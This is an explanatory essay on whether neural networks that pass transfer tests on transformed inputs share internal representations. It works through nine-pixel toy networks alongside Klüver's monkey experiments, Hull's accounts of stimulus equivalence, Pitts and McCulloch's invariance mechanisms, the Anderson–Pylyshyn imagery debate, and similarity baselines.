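# Transfer to Transformed Inputs as Evidence of Shared Internal Representations in Neural Networks

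## What a transfer test is and what it is meant to show

In a transfer test, an experimenter trains a neural network on items in one form and then tests it on transformed versions of them. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and it learns through small adjustments to the strengths of the connections between them. In a typical transfer test, the experimenter uses upright images to train a network to tell a nail, with a flat head on top of a shaft, from a corner, shaped like a capital L. Once the network labels new upright images correctly, the experimenter stops the training, turns the images upside down, and counts how many the network labels correctly.

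If the score holds up, experimenters often conclude that the network treats an upside-down nail as the same kind of thing as an upright one, and that something inside it stands for "nail" whichever way up the nail is. That conclusion is about internal processing, but the score measures only the network's answers. Animal psychologists were already making the same kind of inference about monkeys in the 1930s, and they ran into several of its difficulties.

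### The terms, worked out on nine pixels

A transformation is a rule that changes an input x into a new version T(x) that should keep the same label. Turning an image upside down qualifies if the image shows a nail, but not if it shows a 6 and the network classifies digits, because the result is a 9.

A network's units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the previous layer, starting with the pixels. The numbers in a layer for an input x are the internal activity at that layer, written h(x). Activity represents an item when it carries information about which item is present and later stages can use that information. The last stage, the readout, turns activity into an answer. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and gives one label if the total exceeds a threshold and another if it does not.

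Images of three by three pixels are enough to illustrate the remaining terms. The nail has a black top row and a black middle column, and the corner has a black left column and a black bottom row. Two tiny networks can each tell these shapes apart. The row network has three units, which count the black pixels in the top, middle and bottom rows. Its readout subtracts the bottom count from the top count and outputs "nail" if the result is positive and "corner" if negative. The column network's three units count the black pixels in the left, middle and right columns, and its readout outputs "nail" if the middle count is above 2 and "corner" otherwise.

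| Image | Row counts | Row network's answer | Column counts | Column network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nail, upright | 3, 1, 1 | nail | 1, 3, 1 | nail |
| Corner, upright | 1, 1, 3 | corner | 3, 1, 1 | corner |
| Nail, upside down | 1, 1, 3 | corner | 1, 3, 1 | nail |
| Corner, upside down | 3, 1, 1 | nail | 1, 1, 3 | corner |

Both networks are perfect on upright shapes. Upside down, the row network gets both shapes wrong and the column network gets both right.

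Robustness describes behaviour, and a network is robust to a transformation T if its accuracy does not fall much when inputs change from x to T(x). The column network is robust to inversion, as is a larger network that labels 96 of 100 images correctly when they are upright and 95 when they are upside down. With two equally common labels, a drop to 50 correct would suggest that the network could no longer tell the two classes apart. A drop to nearly zero, as in the row network, means that it still tells them apart but swaps the labels.

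Invariance is a property of a network's internal activity. A layer is invariant to a transformation T if its activity h is the same for the transformed input as for the original, or h(T(x)) = h(x). The column layer is invariant for the nail, whose counts are 1, 3, 1 either way up, but not for the corner. The layer's middle unit, taken alone, is invariant for both shapes.

Equivariance means that transforming the input changes the activity by one fixed rule ρ, the same for every input, so that h(T(x)) = ρ(h(x)). In both tiny networks, ρ reverses the order of the three numbers. The term means little unless ρ is simple (in practice, usually linear), because if a layer gives every input its own pattern of activity, some rule leading from h(x) to h(T(x)) must exist, even if it can only be written as a list of every possible image.

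Invariance guarantees the same answer, because a readout that receives the same numbers gives the same output. A network can also give the same answer without invariance. When the corner turns upside down, its activity in the column layer moves from (3, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 3), a distance of √8, or about 2.8. An upright corner and an upright nail are the same distance apart in that layer, but the column network still classifies the corner correctly in both orientations. The answer stays the same as long as both activities fall on the same side of the readout's threshold. Equivariance alone guarantees nothing about the answers, since both layers follow the same reversal rule but only one of the two networks passes the test.

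In a shared representation, the same units or directions in a layer (a direction is a fixed weighted combination of units) carry the item's identity for both x and T(x), and the output depends on them in both cases. This definition is stricter than invariance, since a unit stuck at zero is invariant to every transformation but useless for recognition. The middle unit of the column network meets the definition, though it carries little information about the item. The network also answers "corner" for a blank image and "nail" for a bare vertical bar down the middle.

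### Klüver's equivalent and non-equivalent stimuli

The method behind these tests comes from Heinrich Klüver (1897–1979), a German-born psychologist who studied under Max Wertheimer, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, and spent most of his career at the University of Chicago. Hardcastle's bibliography in *Klüver, Henrich* lists a long 1931 paper on the equivalence of stimuli in monkeys, and the book *Behavior Mechanisms in Monkeys* followed in 1933. *Heinrich Klüver* (Nahm and Pribram, 1998) describes his apparatus as a horizontal platform with two strings and an object at the end of each. The objects differed in weight, colour or texture, and the monkey pulled one of them in. Klüver trained a monkey to choose, for example, the darker of two disks for a reward, then changed the objects and observed whether it still chose the darker one.

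Maier and Schneirla (1964) report his criterion in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1935. The new pair was equivalent to the training pair if the monkey still preferred one of the two changed objects, and non-equivalent if it no longer had a preference.

In one series the monkeys learned to choose a 450-gram box, which always held the food, over a 150-gram box. A trained monkey would tug at one string and then the other, sometimes several times, before it pulled in the heavy box. Klüver then changed the weights of the boxes, the colour of their fronts, their friction against the floor and the distance the monkey had to pull them, and he put buzzers inside. The monkeys went on choosing the heavier box. When he made the two weights roughly equal, the preference disappeared.

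Klüver needed both parts of this result. The changes that left the choice intact show that the monkey ignores colour, friction, distance and noise, but they do not show which cue it uses. A monkey that chose by a cue Klüver had never varied, such as the smell of food in the box, would have responded to those changes in the same way. That monkey would also have kept its preference when the weights became equal. Klüver's monkeys did not, which ties their choice to weight.

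Klüver found that the monkeys chose by the difference in tension between the strings at the moment of comparison, not by the weight of the boxes. He attached an additional weight to the middle of each string and left slack between it and the box, so that the monkey felt the added weight first. One string had an added weight of 450 grams and a 150-gram box, and the other had an added weight of 150 grams and a 450-gram box. The monkeys preferred the string with the 450-gram added weight and so chose the lighter box, although they watched the boxes carefully and always reached for them to get the food. When each string carried a single weight, the heavier box also pulled harder, so repeating those tests could not have separated the two cues.

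A lost preference is also ambiguous. Maier and Schneirla point out that a change can make the situation so unlike training that the response breaks down even though the feature it depended on is still there. In their example, a difference in brightness between two lights may guide an animal inside a test box but have no effect when the lights are in different parts of a room. A failure is therefore the strongest evidence about the animal's cue if the response survives other changes that look just as drastic.

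The same textbook describes an experiment on a three-year-old boy who learned to pick a box marked with a light grey card, number 5 in a series, over a box marked with a darker one, number 24. The experimenter then offered him cards 1 and 5, and cards 24 and 49. He took the lighter card of each pair on all ten trials, rejecting card 5, which had always brought him the reward, and choosing card 24, which never had. He had learned a response to the relation between the cards. Maier and Schneirla add that results of this type show that the response depends on the whole situation rather than on either object alone, but not that the learner experiences a relation.

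Klüver described his aim in terms of behaviour. In a passage of his 1933 book that Nahm and Pribram quote, he asked "What is it that determines the directions and turns of behavior?" The answer to that question is a feature of the stimulus, such as the tension on a string. Nahm and Pribram describe the method as a way to find which stimuli were similar to the training stimuli "from the monkey's perspective". With that phrase, they move from describing the monkey's choices to describing its internal state.

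### Hull and the routes to equivalence

The American behaviourist Clark Hull wanted to explain why equivalence occurs at all. *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (Hull, 1934) had divided habits into two major types. In the divergent type, one stimulus is linked to many responses; in the convergent type, many stimuli are linked to one response. These convergent stimuli are functionally equivalent, which means only that they all evoke the same response. Hull's 1939 paper, "The Problem of Stimulus Equivalence in Behavior Theory", started from the puzzle that a stimulus sometimes evokes a reaction that the animal or person was never trained to give to it (quoted in *What Sidman Did*, Critchfield, Barnes-Holmes and Dougher, 2018).

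Similarity is one way that two stimuli can become equivalent. Training on one stimulus also strengthens the response to similar stimuli, and the effect weakens as the similarity decreases. According to the university course notes *Attention & Categorization*, Hull held that this generalisation is innate and did not address its causes in the brain. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had earlier proposed that similar stimuli excite neighbouring regions of the cortex, and that excitation spreads from one region to the next. If equivalence comes about this way, the trained response spreads because the two stimuli have effects close together in the cortex, and the animal need not represent them as versions of one item.

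Hull called a very different route mediated generalisation. The two stimuli may have nothing in common physically, but earlier learning links them. Critchfield and colleagues describe a reaction-time experiment from 1926 that illustrates this. A man learned to move his middle finger whenever a light flashed green. On a few later trials, the printed word "green" appeared in place of the light, and he moved his finger. In the usual mediational account, the light and the word both evoke a response the man already has, such as saying "green" to himself, and that response cues the finger movement.

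Critchfield and colleagues also describe a later case in which the steps of such a link are visible. Murray Sidman and his co-workers were teaching a boy with a severe intellectual disability who could already pick out the picture of a cat when he heard the word "cat". They taught him to pick out the printed word when he heard the spoken one. Teaching him 20 words took more than 15 hours over four weeks. He then matched the printed words to the pictures, and the pictures to the printed words, without being taught those pairs, which were connected only through the spoken words.

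Klüver's boxes suggest a simpler explanation than either of these. Two stimuli can share a component, and training may have attached the response to that component from the start. For example, a box with a red front and a box with a green front both pull on the string. The column network passes its test in this way, because the black column in the middle of the nail is still there when the nail is upside down.

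These routes can all produce the same response, but they imply different things about what happens internally. With a common component, one internal signal may serve for both stimuli. With spreading excitation, there are two overlapping signals, and with mediation, two separate paths meet late, at a learned link. Whether two stimuli are equivalent also depends on the system responding to them. Maier and Schneirla note that equivalence varies between species because animals differ in which aspects of a situation they tend to respond to. An animal may even do well on a test of concepts because it happens to respond to the details that stood out to the person who classified the figures. The two tiny networks differ in the same way, since an upright and an upside-down nail are equivalent for one but not for the other.

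### From the same answer to a shared representation

For a network that learned the upright nail x and then saw the upside-down nail T(x), the full inference runs as follows.

1. After training that included x and left out T(x), the network labels x "nail". (Observed.)
2. The network also labels T(x) "nail". (Observed.)
3. If a network gives two inputs the same label, it treats them in the same way. (Inferred.)
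4. If it treats them in the same way, then the same units or directions in some layer carry the item's identity for both, and the output depends on them in both cases. (Inferred.)
5. Therefore x and T(x) have a shared representation in the network. (Conclusion.)

The problem is that "treats" can describe either behaviour or processing. If treating two inputs in the same way means giving them the same label, premise 3 is true by definition, and premise 4 becomes a strong empirical claim about the processing behind every matching pair of labels. If it means processing them in the same way, premise 4 is close to a definition, and premise 3 is the one that could be false. The argument looks sound only to a reader who takes the word in the first sense in premise 3 and in the second sense in premise 4.

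A network built by hand can pass the test without any unit that responds to both versions of the nail. One such network has four units, each of which responds to exactly one of the four nine-pixel images, and a readout that answers "nail" if either nail unit is active. It labels all four images correctly. Training on upright images alone would be unlikely to produce this network, because those images would not teach the readout how to treat the unit for upside-down nails, but an engineer or earlier training on other material could produce it. Only the readout combines the signals from the two nail units, by adding them up. Every network that passes has some step like this, because a linear readout that labels both versions correctly defines a direction on which both fall on the correct side. A good score therefore already implies a shared direction at the final step, so a claim of shared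 representation adds something only if it is about a particular earlier layer.

A label is also a coarse measurement. A network that assigns "nail" a probability of 0.97 for the upright nail and 0.55 for the upside-down nail labels both "nail", although its internal activity may be quite different in the two cases.

Klüver's later work gives a biological example of the same gap. With Karl Lashley, the psychologist who had written the introduction to his book, he removed the occipital cortex, the main visual area at the back of the brain, from monkeys. The animals could still respond to changes in the amount of light, as Nahm and Pribram report. An observer who saw only that response in an intact monkey might have put it down to the visual cortex, and would have been wrong to think that the cortex was necessary. (The surgery was not very exact, and Lawrence Weiskrantz later made a more accurate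 removal.)

Psychologists disagreed about whether to take the inferential steps. Critchfield and colleagues describe one camp that looked for the link between dissimilar stimuli in the nervous system, and assumed that when two stimuli evoke the same response, their neural representations are equivalent or at least connected. Lashley, who belonged to this camp, doubted in 1942 that anyone would understand how the nervous system integrates its activity before solving the problem of stimulus equivalence. Others stopped at premise 2. Hayne Reese wrote in 1968 that stimulus equivalence is a descriptive term, meaning that the stimuli in the test arouse the same response. Sidman also set the internal question aside and studied which experiences make stimuli equivalent. Both sides have used the word "invariant". In 1951, S. S. Stevens described the problem of equivalents as one of finding different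 stimuli for which "some attribute of a response remains invariant", which is robustness in the sense used here.

Sidman's restraint suits a researcher who wants to teach someone to read, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know what a network has learned. For that purpose, passing a transfer test is still evidence of a shared representation, though not proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a network without a shared representation would pass the same test. Suppose a network is equally likely to have a shared representation or not, and that a network with one passes 95% of the time. If a network without one would pass 60% of the time, because the transformation is mild or the answer can be read from one pixel, a pass raises the probability of a shared representation from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If a network without one would pass only 5% of the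 time, a pass raises the probability to 95%.

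## State the claim: internal arrangements that pass the same test

How strongly a pass supports a shared representation depends on what else could have produced it. A network can start treating the two versions of an item the same way at any point between the pixels and the final answer, and each arrangement supports a different claim about its internal processing. All of these arrangements let the network recognise upside-down nails, so an experimenter testing a claim about internal processing has to specify the arrangement and the layer.

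### Five arrangements

Some layer before the output may have an invariant code, as the column layer in the nine-pixel example does for the nail.

A network may instead have an equivariant code, which keeps the two versions apart, and a readout that allows for the difference. A linear readout can give x and T(x) the same score whatever the activity only if it uses just the invariant part of the code, which the rule ρ leaves unchanged. In the column layer, ρ swaps the left and right counts, so the readout has to weight those two equally. Its score then depends only on the middle count and the sum of the outer two, and inversion changes neither.

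A nonlinear readout can sometimes label shapes correctly when no linear readout can. The row layer gives an upside-down nail and an upright corner the same counts, 1, 1, 3, so no readout of those three numbers can label both correctly. Suppose the network has a fourth unit, which is 1 when a mark in the margin shows that the picture is upright and −1 when it shows that the picture is upside down. Multiplying the top count minus the bottom count by this unit gives 2 for the nail and −2 for the corner in both orientations. No linear readout could do this, because neither the difference in counts nor the fourth unit carries any information about the shape on its own.

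A network could also convert each input to a standard form. One part of the network turns an upside-down nail the right way up, and a recogniser that only ever receives upright nails then identifies it. Activity differs between upright and upside-down nails before the conversion and is the same after it.

A network may also have separate detectors whose signals are combined only at the output, as in the hand-built network with one unit for each of the four nine-pixel images. Specialised units also occur in trained networks, and a network trained on transformed copies of every item has the examples it needs to develop a detector for each version.

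Finally, the network may use a feature that the two inputs already share, such as the black middle column of the nail or the tension on the string in Klüver's experiments. A unit that measures such a feature counts as a shared representation, but the network can have it without learning anything about inversion. A claim that a network has learned to treat inverted items as equivalent needs evidence against this possibility in particular.

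### Averaging over transformations and converting to a standard form

In 1947, the logician Walter Pitts and the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch proposed designs for two of these arrangements in *How We Know Universals*. They wanted to know how a net of neurons could give the same output for a chord at any pitch, or for a square of any size or position.

One of them averages over a group of transformations. A group is a set in which any two transformations, applied one after the other, amount to a third member of the set, and in which some member undoes each transformation. The net applies every transformation T in the group to the input x, takes some measurement f of each result, and averages the N values:

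a = (1/N) Σ f(T(x)).

If the input is S(x) instead, where S also belongs to the group, the net averages f(T(S(x))) over every T in the group. As T varies, applying S and then T produces each member of the group exactly once, so the net averages the same terms in a different order and a does not change.

The group for inversion has two members, leaving the image alone and turning it upside down. If f counts the black pixels in the middle column, the average over the group is 3 for the nail and 1 for the corner. If f counts the black pixels in the top row, the average is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for the nail and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for the corner. This second average is invariant but can't tell the two figures apart. To characterise a figure completely, Pitts and McCulloch therefore called for a family of measurements, in general with as many dimensions as the original sheet of neurons.

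In the simplest version, the net has a separate sheet of neurons for each transformation. One sheet shows the image as it is and another shows it upside down. A circuit computes f on each sheet, and another neuron adds the results. Let f be 1 for an exact upright nail and 0 for anything else. An upright nail produces a match on one sheet and an upside-down nail produces a match on the other, but the adding neuron gives the same total for both. An experimenter recording from the matching circuits would correctly report separate detectors in that layer, while one recording from the adding neuron would correctly report an invariant code there.

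This design needs too many neurons to be plausible, so Pitts and McCulloch suggested that the brain might activate the sheets one at a time and feed each to the same circuit for f. They applied the idea to the auditory cortex, where position corresponds to pitch and every octave covers the same distance. Incoming fibres slant upward through the cortex, so a chord reaches each level shifted by a different amount. A rhythmic wave, which they linked to the brain's alpha rhythm, would activate the levels in turn. The deeper cells would then receive the chord as if it were sliding up and down in pitch with its intervals intact. Their activity at any one moment would depend on the chord's pitch, but their total activity over a whole cycle would not.

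An invariant code can look different from the figure it represents. Pitts and McCulloch imagined a layer that responds only to corners and adds up its activity while the cortex enlarges and shrinks a square. The four corners trace four spokes from a common centre. This cross would be the code for a square of any size, and an experimenter who searched the layer for a square pattern would miss it.

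Pitts and McCulloch's other mechanism converts the input to a standard form. Their example was the control of gaze. They proposed that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, computes the centre of gravity of the brightness in the visual field and drives the eye muscles until the eyes point at it. A square that appears off to one side ends up in the centre, and the eyes then receive the same image wherever the square began. In general, the designer picks one version of each figure as the standard, and the mechanism measures the input's distance from it, applies a transformation that reduces that distance, and repeats until the distance is zero.

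For inversion, the standard could be whichever version has more black in the top row than in the bottom row. The mechanism then turns upside-down nails over and leaves upright ones alone. It does the opposite with corners, because an upright corner has more black at the bottom. The recogniser therefore receives upright nails and upside-down corners. This works because any given shape always arrives in one orientation, but the network's answers would not show that it inverts upright corners before recognising them.

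The two mechanisms should differ in timing. Moving the eyes takes longer when the square starts further from the centre, whereas scanning all the sheets takes one full cycle wherever the square is. According to Arbib's *A Note on How We Know Universals*, no experiment seems to have confirmed averaging as a theory of the brain, and Pitts and McCulloch were writing before microelectrodes allowed physiologists to record from single neurons. Averaging is still useful for transfer tests because it proves that very different circuits can achieve the same invariance.

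### Two networks with identical answers

Consider two networks that classify shapes as A or B, whether the shapes are upright or inverted. In both, a positive output score means "A". The shared network has three hidden units (units between the input and the output). One is active for A in either orientation, one for B in either orientation, and one for any upright shape. Its readout subtracts the B unit's activity from the A unit's and ignores the upright unit. The separate network has four hidden units, one for each combination of shape and orientation. Its readout adds the activities of the two A units and subtracts those of the two B units.

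| Input | Shared network: hidden activity | Score | Separate network: hidden activity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A upright | 1, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1 |
| A inverted | 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | +1 |
| B upright | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1 |
| B inverted | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1 |

The networks give these four images the same scores, not just the same labels, so an experimenter who presented only these images and recorded only the output could not tell which network produced it.

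*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved a result of this kind for two noisy networks. One has feedback loops between its four units, and the other passes the signal forward along a chain. At the networks' response delay, each input produces the same output probabilities in both, so no number of such trials provides any evidence about which network is present. Recording one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

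Such differences also arise in training. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of chosen hidden units with those units' activity on another sequence, to find the smallest set that carried the answer. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

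Many different internal codes can produce the same outputs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed linear networks with two layers of weights, where the hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to Qh but leaves every output unchanged. They used this freedom to find a network whose hidden activity for the training items traced the outline of an elephant. They also rearranged a nonlinear network's hidden activity for 1,024 handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants without changing the label of any training image. In the linear networks, even the lowest possible error on a second, unseen dataset left the hidden code largely unconstrained, and a set of transformed items is such a dataset.

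### Teach one version a new response and test the other

New learning separates the two toy networks. The experimenter freezes the hidden layer, attaches a new linear readout with weights v, and teaches it a new response to upright A alone. The readout's score for an input x is the weighted sum v·h(x). One step of gradient descent, the usual method of training, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear readout that direction is h(x) itself, so the step is

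Δv = η e h(x),

where e is the error (the target minus the score) and η is the step size. The score for upright A changes by η e ‖h(x)‖², where ‖h(x)‖² is the sum of the squared activities. The score for inverted A changes by η e h(x)·h(T(x)). Dividing the second change by the first gives the fraction of the new learning that transfers:

transfer = h(x)·h(T(x)) / ‖h(x)‖².

The step size and the error cancel out. Further steps don't change the fraction, because they all point in the same direction. In the shared network, h(x) = (1, 0, 1) and h(T(x)) = (1, 0, 0), so the transfer is 1/2. In the separate network, x and T(x) have no active units in common, so the transfer is 0.

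The fraction that transfers depends on which version the experimenter teaches. In the shared network, a new response to inverted A transfers fully to upright A because the overlap is still 1 and the squared length of (1, 0, 0) is also 1. When upright A is taught, only half transfers to inverted A because the upright unit is also active and accounts for half of the learning.

That half raises the score of the wrong input, because upright B also activates the upright unit. Its score therefore rises as much as that of inverted A. Many readouts also have a trainable constant, which acts like an extra hidden unit that is always 1, so changing it shifts the score of every input. The table gives the change in each score after one lesson on upright A, as a fraction of the change for upright A.

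| Test item | Shared network | Separate network | Separate network with a trainable constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A inverted | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B upright | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B inverted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The separate network with a constant and the shared network give the same result on inverted A. They differ on inverted B, whose score rises by 0.5 in the separate network with a constant and does not rise in the shared network. Activity common to all inputs transfers learning to all of them, so a transfer test needs non-equivalent controls, just as Klüver needed pairs of boxes that did not draw the trained response. The best control is an input with the same transformation but a different identity, as inverted B is here.

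Controls also help prevent misreading a transfer of zero. Suppose the upright unit in the shared network is −1 for inverted shapes instead of 0. The overlap between upright and inverted A is then 1 − 1 = 0, although the same unit still carries A's identity in both. Transfer to inverted B is −0.5, so the gap between inverted A and its control is still 0.5.

Overlap can also come straight from the input. Let A be the nine-pixel nail and B the corner, with the new readout attached directly to the pixels (black is 1, white is 0). The upright nail has five black pixels, and three of them are also black in the upside-down nail, so the transfer is 3/5 = 0.6. That is more than in the shared network, even though there is no hidden layer. The upside-down corner also shares three black pixels with the upright nail, so its score rises by the same 0.6, and the control again shows that the transfer is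 not specific to nails.

A hidden layer can preserve this overlap unchanged. In a linear network, the overlap between the hidden activities for x and x′ is xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′, as Braun and colleagues set out. If W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix, as it is when W₁ rotates the inputs, every overlap in the hidden layer equals the overlap in the pixels. The individual units may look nothing like pixels, but the transfer is the same as it would be from the pixels. Calculating the same fraction for the input shows how much of the transfer could come from overlap already in the input.

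The size of the fraction also doesn't measure how many units the two versions share. If the upright unit in the shared network were three times as active, h(x) would be (1, 0, 3) and the transfer would fall to 0.1. If the A unit had an exact copy and the original readout gave each of the two half the weight, the transfer would rise to 2/3. Neither change affects the network's answers. Braun and colleagues used similar duplications to change the hidden activity of trained networks without changing their output.

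The experimenter can avoid much of this trouble by teaching opposite scores, +1 for upright A and −1 for upright B, starting from zero weights and either alternating evenly between the two or training on both at once. The two lessons change the upright unit's weight in opposite directions and cancel, as they do for a constant. In the shared network, the weights settle at (1, −1, 0) and both inverted shapes receive the full new response, whereas in the separate network neither receives any. The lessons cancel in this simple way only if the irrelevant activity is the same for both shapes.

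Training may also restrict which code a real network uses. Braun and colleagues found that among linear networks that solve a task, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same hidden overlaps, which the training data determine. The data also determine the overlaps in the solutions that best withstand small random changes to their weights. When they trained a nonlinear network from small random weights, its hidden overlaps followed the digit classes. A transfer fraction from such a network is more likely to reflect its task than one from a network built by hand or altered after training.

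### Anderson's mimicry argument and the replies

In the 1970s, psychologists had a similar dispute about mental images. Some held that people store visual information in a picture-like code, and others that they store it as abstract propositions, which are structured statements about objects and their relations. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not show which view was right. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can offset a change in the representation.

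The proof starts from a model with three operations. E encodes a stimulus as an internal state, P changes one internal state into another, and D turns a state into a response. A second model uses a different code. A one-to-one mapping f translates each state of the first code into a state of the second, and its inverse, f⁻¹, is computable. The second model encodes each stimulus as the translation of the state the first model would store. In place of P it uses P\*, which translates the state back, applies P and translates the result forward. In place of D it uses D\*, which translates the state back and applies D. The two models give the same response to every stimulus, and their internal steps correspond one to one. The second model can also reproduce the first's reaction times if it runs the translations fast enough.

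Anderson illustrated this with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In his picture model, the letter is a grid of zeros and ones. The model rotates the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In his propositional model, the letter is a list of line segments with their lengths and angles, and the model changes the letter's orientation value by the same small amount at each step. Both models turn the letter upright this way, so both take longer when it is more tilted. The propositional model does this without translating anything into a grid and back, so a mimicking process can be simple, unlike the clumsy one in the general proof.

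The theorem requires a one-to-one mapping that matches the two codes for every stimulus, a condition Anderson called the preservation of internal distinctions. The row and column layers do not meet this condition. An upside-down nail and an upright corner have the same row counts but different column counts, so no process working on the row counts alone could mimic the column network. Behaviour can therefore rule out a code that has lost a distinction the answers depend on.

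The two toy networks meet the condition, since each hidden state in one corresponds to exactly one in the other. Anderson's argument also applies to the test of new learning. In the separate network, a gradient step on upright A changes the four weights in the proportions 1, 0, 0, 0. A different learning rule that changed them in the proportions 2, 1, 1, 0 would reproduce every result from the shared network. Nobody knows an animal's learning rule in that much detail, so the same experiment on a monkey would not settle the question. With an artificial network, the experimenter chooses the learning rule and freezes the hidden layer. This fixes the process, so the result can count as evidence about the representation.

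Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions and listed five fallacies in the argument. One was the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. Hayes-Roth also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that picture-like models seem to differ from others in this way.

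Zenon Pylyshyn, who was himself on the propositional side of the imagery debate, objected to the idea that matching behaviour makes two theories equivalent. In *Rules and Representations* (1988), he restated the reply he had published in 1979. Two models are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires them to use the same cognitive steps. Suppose two theories predict the same reaction times, but one calculates them from an equation while in the other they follow from the number of operations. Pylyshyn argued that any working psychologist would prefer the second because it explains the times. Anderson responded to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

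Pylyshyn's distinction clarifies what a claim about internal processing asserts, and shows that such a claim can be true or false even if nobody has yet found a way to test it. It does not supply a test, and a preference for the theory that explains more is not a behavioural result. Anderson accepted that other kinds of evidence could help. He thought arguments from simplicity and efficiency might eventually show whether people have one code or several, though not what the codes are like. But he noted that simplicity favoured a single propositional code, while efficiency favoured three, for spatial, verbal and abstract information. Directly observing the code in the brain would settle the matter, but the physiology of 1978 was far from making that possible. In an artificial network, an experimenter can read the activity of every unit.

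Knowing part of the process also makes behaviour more informative. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two networks whose final hidden layers have the same number of units, d, and feed linear readouts. If the networks give identical scores for every output on every input, their final hidden activities differ only by an invertible linear map. Anderson's f could be any one-to-one mapping, but the linear readouts restrict it to invertible linear maps. The theorem requires the activities to span all d dimensions and each readout to have rank d, so that different patterns of activity always produce different sets of scores.

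Under that rank condition, if every output score is the same for x and T(x), the final hidden activity must be the same too, so the layer is invariant for that item. A matching label or a single matching score is not enough to show this. The theorem does not apply to the toy networks because they map three or four hidden units to one score. Even where it applies, it does not determine the transfer fraction, since an invertible linear map can change the overlap between two activities that are not identical. It also covers only the layer that feeds the readout, and earlier layers of the same two networks may process x and T(x) in quite different ways.

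## Choose the transformation and test how far image similarity explains success

The transformation largely determines how easily a network could pass the transfer test without a shared representation. A good transformation keeps the label, changes the features that a shortcut would use, and is new to the network.

### What a transformation should keep and change

An experimenter who tests a network on upside-down capital letters should leave out nine of them and use the other 17. In a plain typeface, H, I, N, O, S, X and Z look the same after a half turn, so a correct answer on one of them doesn't show that the network can recognise rotated letters. A network that recognised upright capitals perfectly and failed on every letter whose appearance changed would still label 7 of the 26 correctly, or 27%, when guessing would give 4%. M and W turn into each other, as 6 and 9 do, so a network that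 labels an upside-down M "W" would be marked wrong even though W is a reasonable answer.

Whether a transformation preserves the label also depends on the task. An upside-down 6 is still a digit, so a half turn preserves its label if the network only has to separate digits from letters. A nail is still a nail after a quarter turn, but the same rotation swaps the labels if the task is to tell a vertical bar from a horizontal one.

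Novelty is harder to check because everything that shaped the network's weights counts as earlier training. Engineers often add mirrored, cropped or recoloured copies of each picture to a training set, and large photo collections show objects such as cups and chairs at many sizes and from many angles. Training on these images exposes the network to those transformations, even if nobody intended it to.

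The nine-pixel nail and corner can be used to compare some common transformations. Suppose a linear classifier is trained only on the pixels of the two upright shapes and places its boundary as far as possible from both. Its score for a new image is the number of filled pixels the image shares with the upright nail minus the number it shares with the upright corner. The classifier labels the image "nail" if the score is positive and "corner" if it is negative. For coloured shapes on a black background, each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, and only matching colours count as shared.

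| Change between training and test | Nail's score | Corner's score | Classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 | both correct |
| Red shapes become green | 0 | 0 | undecided on both |
| Yellow shapes become red | 3 | −3 | both correct |
| Black and white swap | −3 | 3 | both wrong |
| Shapes turn upside down | 0 | 1 | undecided on the nail, wrong on the corner |

The two hue changes give different results because a screen makes yellow from red and green light. A red shape therefore activates half of the inputs used by a classifier trained on yellow shapes, whereas a green shape activates none of the inputs used by one trained on red shapes. Even the harder change, from red to green, leaves every outline in place, and a single layer that adds up the three colours would remove the difference between the two hues.

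Contrast inversion, the swap of black and white, makes the pixel classifier wrong on every item, but it also leaves the outlines in place. Replacing each pixel value x with 1 − x does not change the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels, |x₁ − x₂|. A network that detects edges from these differences passes without having learned anything about nails. A fair test of similarity therefore has to include early-layer features as well as pixels.

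Rotation in the picture plane moves the outlines and changes their directions, which makes it a harder test of edge features. It preserves area, though, so a network could still pass by measuring the amount of black if one shape has more black than the other. Rotation in depth also hides some surfaces and reveals others. The new image cannot be calculated from the old one alone, because two objects may look identical from the front and different from the side. The experimenter therefore has to rotate the object or a three-dimensional model of it. A small turn in depth may change very few pixels, so the type of transformation does not by itself determine how hard the test is.

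### The similarity baseline

The similarity baseline measures that difficulty as the score a simple classifier gets on the same test when it receives only pixels or early-layer features. *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* (Vinken and Op de Beeck, 2021) develops a version for animal experiments, and the same procedure works for a network.

1. Take exactly the items that the animal or network learned, and set the transformed items aside.
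2. Pass all the items through a fixed network, whose weights no longer change, and record the activity at each layer. Keep the pixels as a further set of measurements.
3. Rescale these measurements using the training items alone, so that no information about the test items leaks into the classifier.
4. Train a separate linear classifier on the pixels and on each layer.
5. Score every classifier on the transformed items, with no further training.
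6. Repeat the procedure with random weights in the fixed network, to find out how much its architecture achieves without learning.

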